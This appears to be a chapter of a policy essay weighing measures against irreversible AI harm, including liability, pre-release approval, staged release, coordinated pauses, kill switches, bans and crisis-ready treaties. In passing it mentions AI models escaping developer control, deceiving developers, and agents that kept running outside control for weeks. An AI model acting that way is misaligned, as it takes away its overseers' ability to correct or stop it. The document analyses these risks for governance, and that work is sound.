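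Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. But the owners can't lose more than the $100 billion their company is worth, so the safeguard is worth only $1 billion to them, and they will not buy it. Compulsory insurance would not fix this unless an insurer could pay $1 trillion, and nobody could sue for damages if the disaster killed everyone.

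As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts could award extra damages for a small accident that might easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still can. After the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, a court would have to guess how much worse such an attack could have been, although a regulator would have to guess at much the same thing.

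AI companies disagree about how much liability they should bear. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois, and an Anthropic official told Fortune (2026) that a transparency law should not give developers "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Shavell thought society often does best to combine liability with regulation, which seems right for AI. Regulators will overlook some dangers, and a company that victims can still sue has a reason to look for them.

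### Approval before release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Every six months, each developer would publish a report on the four dangers. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted version, question the company and publish an opinion. Companies might seek out lenient evaluators, so an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

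This is harder for AI than for aircraft. An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, but nobody has a comparable number for a model's tendency to deceive its developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, was much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or who would do the assessing. Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not exist yet. Amodei also warns, from experience with his company's own safety policy, that a rigid list of requirements can direct 95% of the compliance work to things that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks.

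Approval can fail even when the tests are good. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash. They could similarly shut down a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but they could not withdraw one whose weights are public. A regulator should therefore demand much stronger evidence before approving the publication of weights than before approving a hosted service.

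### Who has to prove what

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

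Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it unblocked. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

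The requirement that harm be "imminent" is the worst fit for irreversible harm. If a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the last chance to prevent an attack is before publication, even though the attack may be a year away. A better test would be whether the company's next step can be undone. The standard of proof can also be too high. In the earlier example of a $10 billion gain and a $300 billion loss, a 4% chance of harm was enough to justify waiting, but a court that required proof of danger on the balance of probabilities would allow that system to go ahead.

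Anthropic had reasons to want a court involved. Hashim writes that a capricious government had targeted the company, and an official who can block a model because it is dangerous may also try to block one because its developer annoyed the president. But judicial review need not be slow or one-sided. American federal courts can already order that nothing change for 14 days before they hear both sides, and a similar order could keep a model's weights private while experts argue.

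Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By 30 November Amodei was asking for much more. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he wanted government to be able to block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That power would cover models that companies use only for their own research, which approval before release does not cover.

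### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a model to its own staff, then to chosen testers, then to customers who use it on the company's servers, and take the irreversible step of publishing the weights only at the end. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fears now look exaggerated, but the precaution delayed the full release by only nine months.

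Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, programmers can use the hosted version to fix many of those flaws before attackers get a copy they can alter. Staged release is much less useful for biology, where one customer could do the full damage while the model is still only hosted.

Customers also use the hosted model with its protections on, so their experience reveals little about what it would do if someone trained them away. The developer has to test that itself. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained one of them to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

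Delaying the publication of model weights is hardest on academics who study models' internal workings and on governments that don't want to depend on a foreign company's servers. A law could limit this burden by allowing publication after, say, a year, unless the regulator identified a specific danger. The law would still not protect a country from weights published abroad.

### Stopping when a test fails

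*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop training and deploying it, and other developers should stop work on similar models. The other developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. Developers would resume after passing a safety test, which might be harder than the one that triggered the pause. The pause would protect against training a model too dangerous to contain. It would also reduce the temptation to race, because a company that stopped would know its rivals had stopped too.

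Developers could stop work voluntarily, or because a contract, an auditor they had all hired or a law required it. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the most promising option for now, and wanted a law eventually. Under a contract, a company may prefer to pay the penalty rather than stop. An agreement between competitors to stop work might also break American or European competition law, though an auditor who dealt with each company separately might avoid that problem.

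False alarms would be expensive, because each one would stop the whole industry. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and the test wrongly flags 5% of safe models as dangerous. If all the models are safe, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Cutting the error rate to 1% lowers this to 21%. The threshold for a pause would therefore have to be high, but a higher threshold would miss more of the dangerous models. Alaga and Schuett left open where to set it and which models count as "similar".

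Companies could also manipulate the scheme. A leading company might fake a failed test to hold its rivals back, and one that is behind might do so to catch up. Developers could train models to pass the tests without making them safer. If they kept improving their methods on small models during a pause, capabilities might jump when large training runs resumed.

Amodei now prefers limits triggered by capability to a cap on computing power, because they reward developers for making a model safer. Parekh points out that combining such limits with the power to block training would come close to requiring a licence to train. Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a similar idea hours after Amodei's essay. They want shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, which would rise only as safeguards are shown to work, but they name no enforcer. They also disclosed that OpenAI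 had paused training its most capable models in September. A leading company can evidently stop for a while, but a voluntary pause is little evidence of whether it would obey one triggered by a competitor's failed test.

### Being able to switch it off

Every limit described so far depends on somebody being able to stop the system. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, recommends building two devices into AI systems. A "circuit breaker" interrupts a model when its output meets some condition, for example when the model starts to solve the main problem that prevents a person from making a chemical weapon. A "kill switch" shuts down or suspends the whole system.

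Stopping a training run is fairly cheap, because developers regularly save their progress and can continue later. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle costs $4.8 million a day, and Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping other work ready for the chips. Stopping a model that people already use is harder. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if the main AI providers failed at the same time, banks, hospitals and food distribution could fail too. A government might therefore hesitate to shut the models down.

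Customers should therefore take part in the tests. A hospital that worked without AI for one day every three months would find out whether its doctors could still work that way. It would lose some efficiency but have a reason to keep people with the necessary skills, which is the best protection against irreversible dependence.

An off switch only helps once someone knows there is a reason to use it. UK AISI stopped its runaway tests within an hour of noticing them, whereas OpenAI's agents ran for 54 days. An off switch also can't stop copies running on other people's computers.

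Preventing a coup depends most on who can turn off autonomous weapons. Amodei suggests giving that power to a legal review panel or the courts, and banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use. Testing a model's abilities would do little to prevent a coup, since the plotters would want a model that works perfectly.

### Banning some systems outright

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

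A ban on superintelligence avoids the hardest part of approval, which is showing whether a particular system is safe. But officials can't wait for a test to identify a superintelligence, because by then it would already exist. They would have to ban its precursors, some of which are useful. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. It also reported that Casar considers a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so legislators would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

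A ban gives up the most if the danger turns out to be small. Quasi-option value supports a ban only if safety research continues and someone has the power to lift the ban when the evidence changes. Someone who thinks researchers will never be able to check a superintelligence before it is too late has a stronger reason to support a permanent ban, but that prediction could be wrong.

### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

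Few of these measures have the international support they would need. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits won't change this, because the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders examining model weights. A serious AI accident might briefly change both governments' minds, so diplomats should have treaty texts ready.

The best precedent is the response to the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October. This was much faster than any treaty in the earlier table, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drafted guidelines on the subject. The convention requires countries to report accidents but does not limit what they may build. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor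 safety until 1994.

Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments wanted it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling the core duties of an AI agreement in advance and adding modules for different emergencies, since an attack on banks and a pathogen would need different text. Crossing an agreed red line could activate parts of the agreement. Each country should also prepare emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system. These powers would take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

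A crisis does not always produce rules. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet the agreement that followed omitted much of the important guidance or made it non-binding. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, and the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement power. They think a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, its field has respected experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

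The July attacks met only some of these conditions. The cause became clear and computer security has respected experts, but the main victim was one company and the damage was small. A hotline and talks followed, but no limit on development. An AI-enabled pandemic would hurt every major power, but governments might argue over its origin, as they did with Covid-19.

The plan's greatest weakness is that it depends on a first disaster that leaves people and their institutions intact. It is best suited to cyberattacks and infrastructure failures. It cannot help after extinction or a successful seizure of power, and a gradual loss of human influence might never produce a crisis. Suppose the chance of an irreversible disaster is 10%, a smaller accident would come first in 70% of cases, and a prepared agreement would then prevent half of those disasters. The risk would fall to 6.5%, which is a large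 reduction for the work of drafting an agreement but leaves most of the danger in place.

Governments could improve these odds by responding to near misses. An agreement might take effect when investigators find an AI agent that has kept itself running outside its developer's control for a week, whether or not it has hurt anyone. But voters and legislators who have seen no damage will be less willing to accept the agreement's burdens.

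### When the remedy cannot be undone either

A world agency that could enter any data centre, read any code and stop any project would have some of the powers that make an AI-enabled coup dangerous. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than a national one, because no free countries would remain to show its subjects a better life. Amodei doubts that powerful AI can safely be left entirely to governments or entirely to companies, and wants checks on both.

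The usual way to guard against abuse of an enforcement agency is to share control. Inspectors could establish the facts, a council of states could decide what to do, and national governments could carry it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly like this and has no army. It is hard to imagine the agency taking over the world, but a powerful country can easily obstruct it. An agency that nobody could abuse might be too slow to stop a month-long training run.

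States could reduce this conflict by letting any major member halt a project for a short period, perhaps 30 days, and requiring a large majority to extend the halt. Members would still be tempted to use halts against competitors, so the rules would need to limit how many each member could request.

Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and President Trump did not order the ban's repeal until 2025. Drug regulation is a more serious example. Amodei estimates that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and he fears the system will be overwhelmed when AI produces many more candidates. Officials tend to be too cautious because the public blames them for the harm they allow but seldom for the cures they delay.

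Restrictions are sometimes loosened. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US government issued safety rules two years later, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. The scientists who had asked for the pause also wanted to resume the experiments, which helped. A permanent AI agency might be slower to declare the danger over, because its staff and budget would depend on it.

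Sunset clauses, which end a law unless legislators renew it, are a weaker protection than they seem. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire after four years, but later made 14 of them permanent. This history is also a reason to draft emergency powers before a crisis, when legislators are calmer.

A sunset clause can remove protection against irreversible harm while the danger remains. If legislators must renew a limit every two years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the limit has a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. It is safer to keep the law in force and let individual orders issued under it expire. Under one option in Anthropic's June framework, an agency could act immediately against an imminent catastrophe, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

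A narrow rule preserves most of the benefits of AI. If it covered only the largest general-purpose models, it would not apply to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took far less computing to train. It would also spare small companies the cost of evaluators and lawyers, and so do less to protect incumbents. But a compute threshold becomes less useful over time, so Anthropic's framework allows for a later threshold based on capability, which would bring some small companies under the rules.

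Large companies can also shape the rules in their own favour. Karpf's objection to self-policing also applies to a company that drafts its own regulation. A weak national law can do lasting damage if it overrides stronger local ones. The FRONTIER Act grew from a draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its override clause would have lasted three years. A sunset clause works well there, because states would regain the power to experiment when the override expired. In his November essay, Amodei goes further, asking for a federal law that mostly sets a minimum, which states could exceed.

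### What one country can do alone

A country without frontier developers can still prepare to withstand the damage. Anthropic's framework recommends investing in disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure, which take years to build and so can't be set up during a crisis. A country can make these investments without a treaty, and they would also help against natural threats.

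The United States and China can do more, because they can regulate the companies that build the models. An American approval law would reduce the risk from American models even if China did nothing, although it would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing dangerous weights. Most of the measures that need other countries' cooperation are ones that fail if even one capable developer is not covered.

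| Measure | Irreversible step it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **One country can adopt now** | | |
| Liability without immunity | None directly; makes companies more careful about smaller accidents | Uncertain bills for developers |
| Approval before release | Release of a dangerous model by a company it regulates | Delayed benefits; power for officials |
| Staged release | Publication of dangerous weights by its own developers | Researchers and small firms wait |
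| Tested shutdown, with drills for users | Escape of agents; dependence on AI | Lost output during drills |
| Court control of autonomous weapons and a ban on domestic use | Seizure of power | Less freedom for the army and police |
| Stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure | Collapse after an attack | Public money, perhaps for a disaster that never comes |
| **Needs other countries to work fully** | | |
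| Pauses triggered by capability | Training of a model too dangerous to contain | False alarms that stop the whole industry |
| Limits on publishing weights everywhere | Spread of copies from any country | Less open research; more power for a few companies |
| Ban on superintelligence or recursive self-improvement | Creation of a system people cannot control | Benefits lost, perhaps for decades |
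| Crisis-ready agreement | A second disaster, or the first if a near miss triggers it | Drafting is cheap; emergency powers invite abuse |
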